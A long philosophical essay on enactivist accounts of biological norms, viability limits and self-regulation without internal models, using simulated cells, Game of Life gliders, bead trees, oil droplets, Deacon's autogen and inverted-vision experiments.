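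The 2015 paper also objects more generally that no fact can be the basis of a norm. According to the paper, saying that a bacterium is searching for or avoiding something interprets its behaviour rather than describing it. Barandiaran and Egbert anticipate a version of this objection, crediting David Hume with the point that statements about how things are cannot establish how they ought to be. They answer, following Kant, that norms come from the conditions that make something possible. For instance, people could not communicate in language if everyone lied all the time, so speakers have a norm of truthfulness. Barandiaran and Egbert similarly derive a cell's norms from what it needs to exist.

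This reply supports only the claim that the cell's food level must rise by at least a certain amount if the cell is to survive. It doesn't establish that the cell ought to survive. A modeller could draw a similar field for a candle flame, with oxygen in place of food, and few people would conclude that the flame had gone wrong when it went out. Enactivists could add that a living cell, unlike the flame, regulates itself, but that also describes the cell without establishing that it ought to survive.

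Some of the disagreement is about the word "norm". Heras-Escribano and colleagues accept that a cell's behaviour can be goal-directed, and that conditions of success and failure are necessary for normativity, though not sufficient. Enactivists can keep the weaker notion of goal-directed behaviour that can succeed or fail, and it is probably enough for the question of whether a cell can regulate itself without an internal model. The normative field makes this notion precise, but it doesn't support the stronger claim that a bacterium follows rules of its own making.

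### Ranking the states short of death

Even in the weaker sense, survival may provide too few norms. Barrett, in *The Normative Turn in Enactive Theory*, argues that enactive norms are purely proscriptive, meaning that they forbid an organism to leave the states in which it can persist but don't rank those states. Barrett doubts that such norms can explain how organisms enrich their identity and take on new values, as enactivists say they do. A system that only restores itself may end up better organised than before, but by this standard the improvement is accidental.

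The normative field answers part of this objection. It ranks precarious states, so a cell that needs an increase of less than 0.1 is better off than one that needs more than 0.2, even though both are still alive. But the field is zero throughout the viable region, as Barandiaran and Egbert themselves point out, so Barrett's objection still applies there.

The model contains enough information to compare viable cells by their margin of safety. At a food level of 1.4, a cell that has settled at $A = 7.57$ could suddenly lose about 5.8 units of metabolites and still recover. At 1.12, a cell settles at about 4.5 and could lose only about 1.5. But as with Di Paolo's definition, a full ranking depends on which dangers the cell is likely to meet, and the normative field doesn't include that information. If cells can also burst, as in Egbert's 2013 model, the cell with more metabolites is closer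 to bursting.

Barandiaran and Egbert also suggest that real organisms consist of many processes, each with its own conditions for continuing, and that a state that is viable for the whole cell may be precarious for one of its parts. This could help by adding norms inside the viable region. Each norm would still only require that some process not fail, however, and Barrett also wants to know how enactivism can account for creativity and enjoyment. Enactivists want the same theory to cover people, who have values of that kind, and bacteria, which may not.

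## Where model organisms cross from life to death

Egbert chose the point at which his simulated cell bursts, but the point at which Barandiaran and Egbert's cell starves follows from the cell's own reactions. Enactivists need limits of the second kind, which come from the system itself. A cell that regulates itself relative to a limit its modeller chose is much like Ashby's homeostat, whose limits were also set by its designer.

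### Who decides when a model cell is dead?

*Deriving The Intrinsic Viability Constraint of an Emergent Individual from First Principles* (Beer, McShaffrey and Gaul, 2024) calls a viability limit extrinsic if somebody imposes it from outside, and intrinsic if it arises from the organization and operation of the system's own parts. Only a precarious system, one that can fall apart into the material it is made of, can have an intrinsic limit. Extrinsic limits are far more common in models, mostly for practical reasons.

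Modellers impose the boundary between life and death in very different ways, according to *Matters of Life and Death in Computational Cell Biology* (McShaffrey, Agmon and Beer, 2025). In some tumour models, tissue dies where oxygen falls below a threshold. In a simulation of *E. coli* colonies under antibiotics, a cell dies when a hole in its membrane passes a critical size. Many models of the chemistry of cell death never specify when the cell is dead.

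Laboratory biologists have a similar difficulty because they infer death from its signs. They used to think a cell was bound to die once the outer membranes of its mitochondria, which supply most of its energy, became porous. More recent work shows that the cell can recover if enough mitochondria survive to repopulate it.

An imposed limit can still be a good estimate of a real one. For example, a modeller might measure the temperature at which a bacterium dies and enter it into a program. But the program can't then explain why the bacterium dies at that temperature. That would require deriving the limit from the processes that keep the organism alive. Nobody can yet do this for a real cell, but Beer and his co-authors did it for a much simpler system.

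### The processes that regenerate a glider

Conway's Game of Life takes place on a grid of squares, each either live or dead. At every step, a dead square with exactly three live neighbours comes alive, and a live square stays alive only if it has two or three. A glider is a pattern of five live squares that moves one square diagonally every four steps (*Explaining Emergence*, 2023). In this picture, hash signs mark live squares and letters mark two squares that are currently dead. The glider is travelling down and to the right.

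```
a . . . b
. . # . .
. . . # .
. # # # .
. . . . .
```

In the next step, three of the five live squares stay alive, two die, and two others come alive. So the glider persists even though its parts change. Beer and colleagues also count the layer of dead squares around the live ones as part of the glider, because it separates the glider from its surroundings much as a membrane does.

The analysis treats each square's update as a process that brings the square to life, kills it, or leaves it as it was. The result of each process helps determine which processes can happen next. At the glider's edge, the outcome also depends on squares outside it, so the analysis has to allow for different surroundings. Tracing all the consequences gives a network of 352 processes with 5,912 links between them. Thirty-two of these processes only receive links, and they belong to squares that the glider sheds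 as it moves. The other 320 sustain one another.

Beer and colleagues used only this network to recover the glider's 16 possible configurations (two shapes, each in four orientations and two mirror images) and the surroundings in which it survives. These surroundings fall into six classes according to the change they trigger.

The squares marked *a* and *b* show how small the difference between harmless and fatal surroundings can be. If *a* is alive, it dies at the next step for lack of neighbours, and the glider moves on as it would on an empty grid. If *b* is alive instead, it also dies, but it gives the dead square diagonally below it a third live neighbour. That square comes alive where the glider's membrane should be. One step later, the grid has seven live squares, which no longer form a glider.

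To cover every such case, Beer and colleagues considered a block of 78 squares containing the glider, its immediate surroundings and a further ring. The outer ring matters because the glider moves into squares whose next state depends partly on that ring. Of the arrangements with a glider at the centre, about 183 trillion preserve it at the next step and about 144 quadrillion destroy it, so roughly one in 786 is safe. (This gives equal weight to every arrangement, and most of them are crowded with live squares. A glider on an empty grid lasts forever.)

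These limits follow from the rules of the game and the glider's organization rather than being set by hand, though Beer and colleagues concede that they still depend partly on the observer. They count the glider as destroyed if anything disrupts its organization, even briefly. *Biological Organisation and Viability* (Gaul, 2025) shows a disturbed block, a group of four live cells in a square that normally stays unchanged. Two extra cells come alive in its membrane, and a step later it is an ordinary block again. Under the strict definition, the block has died and come back, but a more lenient observer would say it survived and would draw the boundary elsewhere.

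The glider is robust because it survives some disturbances, sometimes with a changed direction or shape. But it doesn't regulate itself, because none of its responses depends on whether it is heading for destruction. Two gliders with identical immediate surroundings can have different fates because their outer rings differ, and the outer ring can't affect a glider until the next step, when it may be too late to respond. A glider at the boundary has no time to respond either, because the boundary consists of the arrangements that destroy it in one step.

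### Doomed states and the mortality manifold

An organism that survives the next step may still die later. For some starting patterns in the Game of Life, the only known way to find out what happens after 1,000 steps is to run them. McShaffrey and Beer use a method called viability space decomposition to study long-run survival in models written as differential equations with imposed limits. It separates living states that lead to death from those that let the organism survive indefinitely if nothing disturbs it.

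One could do this by simulating a very large number of starting states. Their method finds the dividing lines directly:

1. Go along the viability boundary and check which way the state is moving at each point. Where it moves outward, the organism dies. Where it moves inward, the organism recovers.
2. Find the points between these stretches, where the motion is tangent to the boundary, meaning that it runs along the edge.
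3. Follow the motion forward from each tangent point, and keep the point if the organism survives from there. McShaffrey and Beer call it a mortality point.
4. Follow the motion backward in time from the mortality point. The path is a mortality manifold, which is a curve if the model has two variables. In a model with three, a whole curve of mortality points traces out a surface.

This works because each state in such a model has only one future and one past, so paths can't cross. A system that starts just to one side of the manifold hits the boundary, while one that starts just to the other side misses it and survives. Some dividing lines, such as the one between growth and decline in Barandiaran and Egbert's model, don't come from the boundary, and standard methods already find them.

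McShaffrey and Beer first applied the method to a cell that can't move. It contains two molecules, and each helps to make the other from its own kind of food. With their constants, the amounts $M_1$ and $M_2$ change according to

$$\frac{dM_1}{dt} = 1.12\,\frac{M_2^3}{64 + M_2^3} - 0.05\,M_1, \qquad \frac{dM_2}{dt} = 0.24\,\frac{M_1^3}{64 + M_1^3} - 0.05\,M_2$$

The cell dies if either amount falls below 0.1, and it bursts if the total exceeds 20. If it survives, the amounts settle at about 13.8 and 4.7. The motion is tangent to the boundary at three points, but only one of them, on the bursting limit at about 14.8 and 5.2, leads to survival.

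Solving the equations numerically for two starting states shows why the mortality manifold is useful. A cell with 18.5 of the first molecule and 1.4 of the second is only 0.1 short of bursting, but its total falls immediately and it survives. A cell with 8 of each is 4 short of bursting, but it has enough of the second molecule that the first grows faster than the second shrinks, and it bursts after about 17 units of time.

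### What behaviour adds

In the next model the cell has the same chemistry and the same limits, but it can move along a line. Food for the first molecule is plentiful at the right end, and food for the second at the left. The cell heads for the food of whichever molecule it has less of. If $s$ is the first molecule's share of the total, the cell's position $X$ changes at the rate

$$\frac{dX}{dt} = 2\left(\frac{0.5^{20}}{0.5^{20} + s^{20}} - 0.5\right)$$

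At a share of 0.4 the cell moves right at a speed of about 0.98, and at 0.5 it stays where it is. The rule doesn't include the cell's lower limit of 0.1 or its bursting limit of 20. The 20 that appears in the rule is an exponent that makes the response steep, and it matches the bursting limit only by coincidence.

The surviving cells end up in the middle with about 6.4 of each molecule. Many of the cells that die swing from side to side first. While such a cell heads for one food, the other molecule runs down, so it turns back, until one molecule falls below 0.1. A single curve separates the two ways of starving in the cell that can't move, but in the moving cell they form alternating bands on a map of starting states. The bands get thinner toward the region of survival, so a small difference at the start can change which way the cell starves.

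The method also revealed two thin fatal regions, one near each lower limit, that simulations of a million starting states per map had missed. The two models have different food supplies, so comparing them doesn't show whether moving saves more cells than staying put. Real cells are subject to noise. With noise in the model, every cell dies eventually, and preliminary work suggests that the sharp manifolds blur into bands across which expected lifespan changes steeply.

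The moving cell regulates its encounters, but it is not strictly adaptive because it responds to the balance between its two molecules rather than to whether its condition is improving. A cell halfway between the foods with one unit of each molecule starves without moving. The cell also does not respond to the total amount of the molecules, so it keeps moving toward food even when it is about to burst.

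### Near the boundary but safe

The problem for adaptivity is easier to see in a simpler case. Suppose a cell burns one unit of energy per unit of time and moves straight toward food at speed one. It dies if its energy would fall below zero, and it can feed as soon as it arrives. If it starts with energy $E$ at distance $d$ from the food, it arrives after $d$ units of time with $E - d$ left.

| Energy | Distance | What happens |
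|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8 | Dies after 5 units of time, still 3 from the food |
| 5 | 5 | Arrives just as its energy reaches zero |
| 5 | 3 | Arrives with 2 units left |
| 1 | 0.5 | Arrives with 0.5 left |

The cell with energy 5 at distance 8 is a long way from zero, and it is doomed. The cell with energy 1 at distance 0.5 is almost out of energy, and it is safe. The dividing line is where energy equals distance. Following the motion backward from zero energy and zero distance produces this line, so it plays the part of a mortality manifold. (Its starting point is a corner where feeding begins, and not a smooth tangent point, but this makes no difference to the argument.)

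Nearness to the viability boundary is a poor guide to danger, and regulation that starts only near the boundary can start too late. Suppose a cell uses one unit of energy per unit of time, whether or not it moves, and stays put until its energy falls to 2. If it has 6 units and food is 4 units of time away, it could leave now and arrive with 2. Instead it waits, sets off with 2, and dies halfway. To reach the food, it had to leave by the time its energy fell to 4.

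Di Paolo's definition requires regulation only when a system is close enough to the boundary, but doesn't specify how close. It does require the regulation to work, so the cell that waited too long doesn't count as adaptive in that situation. A defender could also measure closeness from the dividing line, by the margin $E - d$. This seems to be the best reading of the definition, but Di Paolo wanted a system to be able to recognise tendencies in its own present states, and the margin isn't a state of the cell. The cells at distances 8 and 3 both have energy 5, falling at the same rate, so their energy doesn't distinguish the one that will die.

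The dividing line also depends on what the cell can do, as it did for Barandiaran and Egbert's precarious cells. If the cell with energy 5 at distance 8 moved at speed two and used the same energy per unit of time, it would arrive with 1 unit left.

### Can a system change its own fate?

Gaul thinks intrinsic limits cause a deeper problem for adaptivity. If a limit follows from everything a system does, it already reflects the effects of the system's regulation. Given its state and surroundings, a bacterium that turns away from poison was always going to turn away, so it was on a safe path from the start. To say it changed its path, one must separate a "regulator" from the rest of the bacterium and ask what the rest would have done alone. Gaul argues that observers make this separation for their own explanatory purposes. On this view, a system can be close to death only in the sense that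 it has little time left. Proxies don't help, because only an observer can connect a proxy with the limit.

Gaul is right that no state in a deterministic model crosses from the doomed side of a mortality manifold to the safe side. But in such a model, a car that stops before a wall was also never going to hit it, and that doesn't mean its brakes did nothing. If the brakes are a separate part, we can work out what would have happened without them. Barandiaran and Moreno argue that adaptivity requires a similar part in an organism, a regulatory subsystem that is partly decoupled from the rest. *E. coli* seems to meet this condition. Cells without the receptor Aer still live and swim but no longer avoid hydrogen peroxide, so an experimenter can observe what the rest of the cell does without that regulator. No such part can be removed from a glider, so Gaul's objection is much stronger for gliders.

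Gaul instead defines good and bad by behaviour. Low nutrient levels are bad from *E. coli*'s perspective because it avoids them. This definition doesn't need a viability boundary, but it makes mistakes hard to describe. By this standard, the mutant that swims toward galactose it can't digest would be swimming toward something good.

Following Barrett, Gaul also suspects that Di Paolo's account is implicitly representational, because it makes the experience of value correspond to something in the system, its distance from the boundary. The energy example counts against this, because the margin $E - d$ depends on both the cell and its food, and no part of the cell has to equal it. The difficulty is instead that the cell needs to respond to the margin in time.

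### Earlier warning without an environment model

The simplest solution is to act before energy runs short. *E. coli* swims up a sugar gradient whether or not it is short of energy, so it doesn't need to detect when a shortage has become urgent. This works well if there is a gradient to follow and moving uses little more energy than staying still.

A cell that benefits from staying where it is could use a proxy for distance. Suppose food at distance $d$ has a smell of strength $10 - d$, and the cell sets off when its energy and the smell strength add up to 11. Food at distance 4 has a smell of 6, so the cell leaves with 5 units of energy and arrives with 1. It always arrives with 1, provided it had enough energy to begin with. Natural selection could set this threshold at 11, because cells with a lower threshold would starve more often and cells with a higher one would leave good places too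 early.

The rule depends on the smell keeping its usual relation to distance. Suppose a new kind of food has a stronger smell, $14 - d$, which is 10 at distance 4. The cell then waits until it has 1 unit left and dies at distance 3 from the food. Beer and colleagues cite earlier work that also found that an agent can stay viable by sensing an adequate proxy instead of its essential variables, but that its behaviour may be more fragile.

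The cell's response to the smell might represent distance to the food, for the same reasons that methylation might represent past sugar. It guides the cell in place of the distance, and it can mislead the cell. But it hardly counts as a model of the environment, because it can't keep track of food the cell no longer smells or predict what will happen if the cell moves.

Layered regulation can correct a rule that has stopped working. Suppose a cell uses 1 unit of energy per unit of distance and sets off for food whenever its energy falls to 3. A slower process raises this trigger by 1 each time the cell arrives with less than 1 unit left. With food at distance 2, the cell arrives with 1 and the trigger stays the same. If the nearest food is later at 2.5, the cell arrives with 0.5, and next time it sets off at 4. The slower process has no information about where the food is and responds only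 to low energy on arrival, so it can correct the trigger only if the cell survives the trip. If the distance jumps from 2 to 6, the cell dies on the first trip after that. The trigger also comes to reflect how far away food has recently been, so a critic could call it a crude record of the surroundings.

Neither method works if the system receives the same input in danger as in safety. The glider's outer ring is the extreme case. Even a system with a very good model of its environment couldn't tell the two situations apart, unless its earlier inputs had differed.

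An environment model becomes useful in that exception. Suppose a cell with 10 units of energy swims directly away from its food until it can no longer smell it. It has to turn back by the time it has 5 units left. It could do this without a map, because in still water the energy it has used equals its distance from the food. But if a current doubles its outward speed, it is 10 units away when its energy reaches 5, and it can't get back even if the current stops. To turn in time, it would need some internal state that tracked how far it had drifted from food it could no longer detect. That state would be an environment model in a fairly ordinary sense, and it could be wrong. It would still represent only where the food is, and a cell that swam away from food could use the same record.

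## Non-living systems that maintain themselves

A cell that steers by a chemical around it or by its own energy supply relies on a link between signal and movement that natural selection would normally explain. Some non-living systems also move toward what sustains them, although they have no ancestors and nobody gave them a target. If this counts as self-regulation, they are probably the clearest case of it without an internal model, and if not, it should be possible to say what they lack.

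Non-living systems that maintain themselves are dissipative structures, organised patterns that last only while energy or matter flows through them. A whirlpool, for example, disappears when the water stops draining, whereas a rock persists without a supply of anything.

### A tree of metal beads

In *End-Directed Evolution and the Emergence of Energy-Seeking Behavior in a Complex System* (2015), Kondepudi, Kay and Dixon put 10 to 60 chromium beads, each 4 mm across, in a dish of oil. A grounded metal ring surrounded the beads in the oil, and an electrode hung about 4 cm above the surface. When they applied 15,000 to 30,000 volts between the electrode and the ring, the beads left the middle of the dish and formed strings that grew toward the ring. Once a string touched the ring, the current jumped and a tree formed. Its branches swayed, and its base could slide along the ring.

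The experimenters described the tree's behaviour by its rate of entropy production, which measures how fast a system turns usable energy into heat:

$$\Sigma = \frac{VI}{T}$$

Here $V$ is the voltage, $I$ the current and $T$ the temperature. At 26,000 volts, 50 microamps and 295 kelvin, the entropy production $\Sigma$ is about 0.0044 watts per kelvin. The voltage was fixed and the temperature hardly changed, so in this system higher entropy production just means more current.

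Several tests suggested that the tree moves toward places where more current flows:

- Two plastic gates confined the base of an unbranched tree to a region of low current. When the experimenters opened one gate, the tree moved to a region of higher current.
- They tilted the dish by 5 degrees for 5 seconds, which shifted the tree to a worse place. It moved back.
- They coated part of the ring with a material that conducts poorly. The tree slid as far as the edge of the coating and then backed away.

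The tree also repaired itself. When the experimenters broke off a branch, the beads reattached, sometimes in a different arrangement, and the current returned to its earlier level. Twenty beads arranged as ten short trees carried less current than one long tree, and after a tilt the short trees tended to join together.

Kondepudi and colleagues called this energy-seeking behaviour, and said that no theory yet explained why the current rose.

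### What pulls the tree

De Bari, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Oscillatory dynamics of an electrically driven dissipative structure*, proposed a mechanism for one part of the behaviour, the swinging of a tree whose base stays in place. Charge from the electrode collects on the oil and attracts the bead at the tree's tip. The tip also drains the charge around it to ground. In their model, the charge $y$ at a given spot changes according to

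$$\frac{dy}{dt} = \sigma(C - y) - \frac{c_1\,y}{d^2 + c_2}$$

where $C$ is the most charge the spot can hold, $d$ is its distance from the tip, and $\sigma$, $c_1$ and $c_2$ are constants. The first term is supply and the second is drainage. With all three constants set to 1, as in most of their simulations, the spot under a motionless tip settles at half its maximum charge, while a spot three units away settles at 91 per cent. At high enough voltages, any small sideways movement then grows. The tip swings toward the fuller region and drains it, and meanwhile the charge recovers where the tip used to be.

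Two experiments with a magnet under the dish supported this explanation. In the first, the magnet held the tip still for about 100 seconds, which should have let charge build up elsewhere. On release, the tip moved at 8.3 mm per second, faster than its usual 6.8. In the second, the tree carried more current when it could swing. After subtracting an estimate of the current that would flow without the tree, De Bari and colleagues found that the remaining current averaged 51 per cent of its peak during swinging and 35 per cent when the magnet held the tip near the electrode.

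So the tree does not have to compare places or record where the current was high. The charge that pulls the beads also flows through them, so in this dish a tree that moves where it is pulled also tends to get more current. This link between pull and current is a physical coincidence that is useful to the tree.

The tree's limits are in one respect more its own than those of Ashby's homeostat, because nobody chose a number at which the tree counts as broken. It falls apart when the voltage goes off, but it does nothing to keep the voltage on.

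### Does the tree aim at entropy?

Some researchers explain such behaviour by a principle of maximum entropy production, the idea that systems driven far from equilibrium tend toward states that produce entropy faster. In *Dissipative Structures, Organisms and Evolution*, Kondepudi, De Bari and Dixon (2020) give an ordinary resistor as a counterexample. At a constant voltage, the resistor heats up, which raises its resistance and so reduces both the current and entropy production. They think the principle fits the bead tree, but are agnostic about whether it drives biological evolution.

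Even where the principle seems to hold, it can be unclear which system it describes. *Competition for Survival and the Law of Maximum Entropy Production* (2026) reports experiments in which conducting particles form chains in an electric field. Entropy production inside the chains rises to a peak and then declines, while the total for the chains and their supply circuit keeps rising. A simple circuit behaves the same way. Suppose a 10-volt supply has a resistance of 1 ohm in its own wiring, and the structure's resistance falls as it grows:

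| Resistance of structure (ohms) | Current (amps) | Heat in structure (watts) | Heat in whole circuit (watts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 16 | 20 |
| 1 | 5 | 25 | 50 |
| 0.25 | 8 | 16 | 80 |

From the second row to the third, the structure's entropy production falls while the circuit's rises. If the structure's goal were to maximise its own entropy production, this change would be a failure. The goal could instead belong to the whole circuit, but then it wouldn't be the structure's goal. In either case, the principle doesn't give the structure a purpose of its own.

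Higher entropy production can also be bad for the thing that produces it. Kondepudi and colleagues describe pellets of benzoquinone, a solid that dissolves slowly and propels itself across water by changing the surface tension. The pellets gather in flocks and tend to move to water that contains less dissolved benzoquinone, where they dissolve faster. This increases entropy production but shortens the time a pellet lasts. Suppose the water can hold 10 units of benzoquinone and the dissolving rate is proportional to the room left. A pellet then dissolves twice as fast where the water already holds 2 units as where it holds 6, so it lasts half as long.

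### Oil droplets and Egbert's model

Chemists have made oil droplets that propel themselves in a similar way. *Metabolism and motility in prebiotic structures* (Hanczyc, 2011) suggests that droplets able to sense their surroundings and "move to avoid equilibrium" could be very primitive examples of life. *Like living cells, oil-in-water droplets reach out with 'arms'* (Sholtis, 2025) reports on droplets that grow extensions toward or away from particular chemicals.

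One kind of droplet contains a fuel that reacts with alkaline water at the droplet's surface. The reaction runs faster on the side facing more alkaline water, and its product changes the surface tension there. The surface then flows away from that side. This flow drives the droplet toward the more alkaline water, so the reaction moves the droplet to where the reaction runs faster.

Egbert (2021), in *Self-preserving mechanisms in motile oil droplets*, simulated such a droplet to find out whether this counts as self-preservation. The reaction is

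$$P + H \rightarrow 2A$$

where $P$ is the fuel, $H$ stands for alkalinity and $A$ is the product that changes the surface tension. Egbert requires a self-preserving system to be a dissipative structure that changes its interaction with its surroundings in a way that tends to prolong its existence. If the change also responds to how well the system is managing to persist, the behaviour is "viability-based".

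In the first experiment, the droplet began with a fixed supply of $P$. It moved toward more $H$, but used up its fuel and stopped before it reached the place with the most $H$. When Egbert held the droplet still, the reaction lasted longer and made the same total amount of product.

The second experiment let the droplet pick up more $P$ from the water. $H$ was most concentrated at one point and $P$ at another, 3 mm away. When the concentrations didn't run down, the droplet swung back and forth between the two points before settling between them. The reaction there ran faster than in a droplet held at the starting point. The droplet swings because the reaction rate depends on $P$ multiplied by $H$. Suppose that near the $P$ peak, the side of the droplet facing $H$ has 9 units of $P$ and 2 of $H$, while the other side has 10 and 1. Multiplying them gives 18 and 10, so the droplet moves toward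 $H$, the scarcer ingredient.

Egbert then made $P$ harder to absorb, and the droplet settled closer to the $P$ peak without being given a new target. The change in the reaction's requirements shifted where it ran fastest, and the droplet's resting place shifted with it. This is the best evidence in the model for viability-based behaviour, and the droplet's response resembles that of the simulated cell that steers by its own metabolism.

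But a faster reaction uses up a fixed supply of fuel sooner. With 12 units of fuel, a reaction that uses 1 unit per hour lasts 12 hours, and one that uses 3 lasts 4 hours. Moving to where the reaction runs faster prolongs it only if that place also supplies more fuel. When Egbert let the droplet deplete the water around it, the droplet ended up short of $P$ in water it had already exhausted. Real droplets are often in the same position as the one in the first experiment. According to *Droplets*, a review of this research, experimenters had mostly started their droplets far from equilibrium and then left the system closed, though a robotic workstation could now keep them supplied.

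According to Egbert, what preserves itself is the combination of the reaction, the surface flow and the movement, rather than the droplet, since oil in water is stable without any energy supply. If the fuel runs out, that combination ends while the droplet stays afloat.

### García-Valdecasas's objections

García-Valdecasas (2021), in *On the naturalisation of teleology*, argues that self-organising processes create local order by using up the differences in energy or material that drive them, and that they do this as fast as they can. They therefore tend to destroy the conditions they depend on. A candle flame, for example, burns up its wax, and such a process can continue only if it is supplied from outside. On this view, self-preservation cannot be the purpose of these processes.

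The droplet without a fuel supply and the benzoquinone pellets fit this description well. The argument is weaker as a general law because it relies on the principle of maximum entropy production, which even the bead experimenters restrict to certain systems. Organisms also use up their food, so they would have to differ in how they respond to this, for instance by slowing down or moving on before the supply is gone.

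García-Valdecasas's second objection is that autopoiesis cannot be what gives organisms purposes, because autocatalytic sets can be autopoietic without having any. In one such set, molecule A speeds up the production of B, B speeds up the production of C, and C speeds up the production of A. These processes depend on one another and regenerate the set, so he thinks it has the defining features of autopoiesis. But nothing benefits from them, since the new A molecules are different molecules from the old ones and "the set" is only an abstraction.

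Maturana and Varela's answer was that an autocatalytic set does not make its own boundary. Something else, such as a test tube, holds it together. García-Valdecasas replies that insisting on a physical wall looks arbitrary, because Varela wanted to define life by its processes and not by its materials. But a cell's membrane is part of the process, because the reactions inside the cell make it. Without a container, A, B and C would drift apart in open water and their reactions would stop, so excluding the set seems reasonable.

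The demand for a beneficiary is harder to answer. It also applies to later theories in which the parts of an organism maintain one another and a part's function is its contribution to that maintenance. García-Valdecasas points out that hearts are necessary for heart attacks, but heart attacks are not what hearts are for. Defenders of these theories can reply that heart attacks do nothing to maintain the organism. He would still ask why maintaining the organism counts as a benefit, and to whom.

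### Deacon's autogen

The anthropologist Terrence Deacon designed a hypothetical system, the autogen, to show how a beneficiary might first appear. It resembles a virus that has no genes and needs no host. Two self-organising processes make it up. One is an autocatalytic set, and the other is self-assembly, in which molecules fit together into a shell without outside help, as the protein coats of viruses do. They work together as follows:

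1. The catalysts make more of one another from raw materials nearby.
2. A by-product of these reactions is the molecule that forms shells.
3. Shells form mostly where the by-product is most plentiful, which is also where the catalysts are. A closing shell therefore tends to trap a full set of them.
4. The closed shell keeps the catalysts together and cuts them off from fresh materials. The reactions stop, and the autogen is inert.
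5. If heat or a collision breaks the shell, the catalysts meet new materials, the reactions restart and the shell re-forms. If the pieces scatter but can still react, there may be two autogens where there was one.

On their own, the catalysts would react until they used up the raw materials or drifted apart, and the shell molecules would form shells until none were left. When the two processes are linked, each supplies what the other needs and stops it before it runs out of material. Suppose there are 100 units of raw material, and a set of catalysts makes a new shell after using 10. An unenclosed set would consume all 100, while an autogen would have 90 left for later repairs.

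Deacon argues that this mutual restraint makes the autogen an individual, because it holds the parts together and reconnects them after damage. García-Valdecasas adds that the restraint gives the work a beneficiary, the individual whose integrity it preserves. He describes repair as movement toward a "target state", which he defines as the arrangement in which the capacity for repair survives. No molecule stores a description of this state, so if he is right, the autogen acts for itself without an internal model of what is good for it.

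The autogen's chemistry is a good answer to the worry about self-exhaustion, but it is less clear that it produces a beneficiary. A critic could accept every step in the list and say that the autogen restores itself, much as the bead tree does, without anything being good for it. García-Valdecasas answers the charge that the theory simply assumes benefit by saying that it grounds benefit in physical self-repair. But someone who doubts that self-maintenance benefits a cell will have the same doubt about self-repair. García-Valdecasas also concedes that Deacon's original version did not treat individuality as central, and that later work had to develop the point.

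The autogen also isn't adaptive in Di Paolo's sense. An intact autogen does nothing as it drifts toward water hot enough to destroy it. It responds only once its shell has broken, and it responds the same way whatever broke it.

### Adopting a gradient as a proxy for value

A recent proposal compares the bead tree and the autogen with Barandiaran and Egbert's model of a cell, and holds all three to a stricter standard. Under this standard, norms guide a system's behaviour only if the system discriminates between better and worse at the time and this discrimination steers what it does. Behaviour that just happens to turn out well, or that only past selection explains, does not qualify. The proposal defines value broadly, as any ranking of states as more or less favourable for something.

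The proponents take conscious discomfort as a guide to what this requires. A person shifting in a chair may not know what is wrong or which position would be best, but some positions feel worse than others, and that is enough to direct the search. The proponents look for a similar but unconscious influence in simple organisms, one that varies in degree and pushes toward better states without specifying a final goal. Organisms cope with an open-ended range of situations, so the proponents doubt that they work from stored goals.

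None of the three models has all the desired properties. The normative field ranks a cell's states but has no effect on the cell. Deadly radiation, for example, is bad for people, but they can't feel it, so its badness doesn't guide them. The timescales also differ, because a metabolism's survival depends on a whole network of reactions over time, while each reaction responds only to the molecules present at that moment.

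The bead tree responds to small differences and can change shape to get around obstacles, but it may not be an individual to which norms could apply. The proponents distinguish influences that the tree can't affect, such as the supply voltage, from those that it both affects and responds to, such as the charge on the oil. The more its survival depends on the second kind, the more autonomous it is. They leave the question open, though the voltage, the oil and the size of the dish all count against the tree. The autogen is more plausibly an individual, but it doesn't discriminate among the states in which it is intact.

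The solution they propose is that an individual can adopt a gradient to which its parts already respond, and use it as a proxy for value. This requires two things:

1. The tendency to follow the gradient belongs to the processes that make up the individual, and following it roughly matches what the individual needs.
2. Conditions that belong to those same processes, and not to an experimenter's set-up, direct the tendency.

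If a primitive cell's chemistry already drew it toward some substance, the cell wouldn't need to detect its own viability. Its self-production would only need to use this attraction in a way that usually kept the cell going.

An obvious objection is that such a cell detects the proxy, not value. The proponents answer that the substance has value for the cell because of what the cell is, so the cell makes the substance a proxy for its own good by directing its response. They accept that this works only in a limited range of contexts. The *E. coli* that swim toward a sugar they can't digest are outside that range, and the proposal includes no mechanism by which they could detect this.

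The second condition matters most, and it is hard to say which systems meet it. In *E. coli*, natural selection built the link between receptors and motors. If that history disqualifies the link, most bacterial behaviour does not meet the condition. If it is enough that the cell now builds and maintains the link itself, ordinary sugar-seeking meets it, even though the cell seeks sugar whether or not it is starving. The proponents seem to want something in between, in which the individual's own state affects how it follows the gradient. They know of no real system described in enough detail to confirm that it does this.

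They also deny that an adopted gradient reintroduces representation, because the system interacts directly with its surroundings and has no predefined goal state. This is a good reason to deny that the system has a stored target, but it doesn't exclude every kind of representation. Charge pulls the bead tree directly, so no intermediate state could misrepresent the charge. In *E. coli*, a chain of signals links sugar to the motors, and whether those signals represent anything is a separate question.

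### Moving toward energy and regulating oneself

One way to tell whether a system only moves toward its energy source is to imagine that the source becomes harmful. If the most highly charged part of the dish carried enough current to melt the beads, the same pull would still draw the tree there. The droplet would do somewhat better. A poison that slowed its reaction would tend to repel it, because the reaction would run faster on the side facing away from the poison. But a chemical that sped up the reaction until the fuel ran out would attract the droplet.

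A system that regulates itself for its own sake would have to do more than either of these systems does. Its response would have to depend on whether its own processes were becoming more or less able to continue, and change when following the gradient began to threaten them. Those processes would also have to produce and maintain the parts that respond. The beads and the oil would remain if the tree and the reaction stopped, whereas a bacterium's receptors and motors eventually fall apart if its metabolism stops. Energy taxis in *E. coli* comes closer to meeting both conditions than either system does, although the cell's internal signal can mislead it.

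Neither condition requires a record of what is good for the system.

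## Adapting to inverted vision

For 124 days, from November 1946 to March 1947, the Austrian psychologist Ivo Kohler wore spectacles day and night that reversed his view of the world. He could have taken them off at any time, so his survival was hardly at stake. People who wear such spectacles for long enough still learn to move about almost normally, which is awkward for enactivists who trace every norm to metabolism. Di Paolo built a simulated robot to study how such adaptation could work.

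### What the goggle wearers learned

*The world is upside down* (Sachse, Beermann and colleagues, 2017) describes experiments by a group at the University of Innsbruck that included Kohler. For the first three days, people wearing goggles that swapped top and bottom saw everything upside down and made many mistakes. They held a cup the wrong way up when somebody was about to fill it, or stepped over a ceiling lamp that seemed to be on the floor. By the fifth day, an object could suddenly look upright if they traced its shape with their hands. From the sixth day, they saw the world upright and moved correctly. Wearers in these experiments also rode bicycles and motorcycles and went on ski tours. When they took the goggles off, the world looked upside down again for a few minutes.

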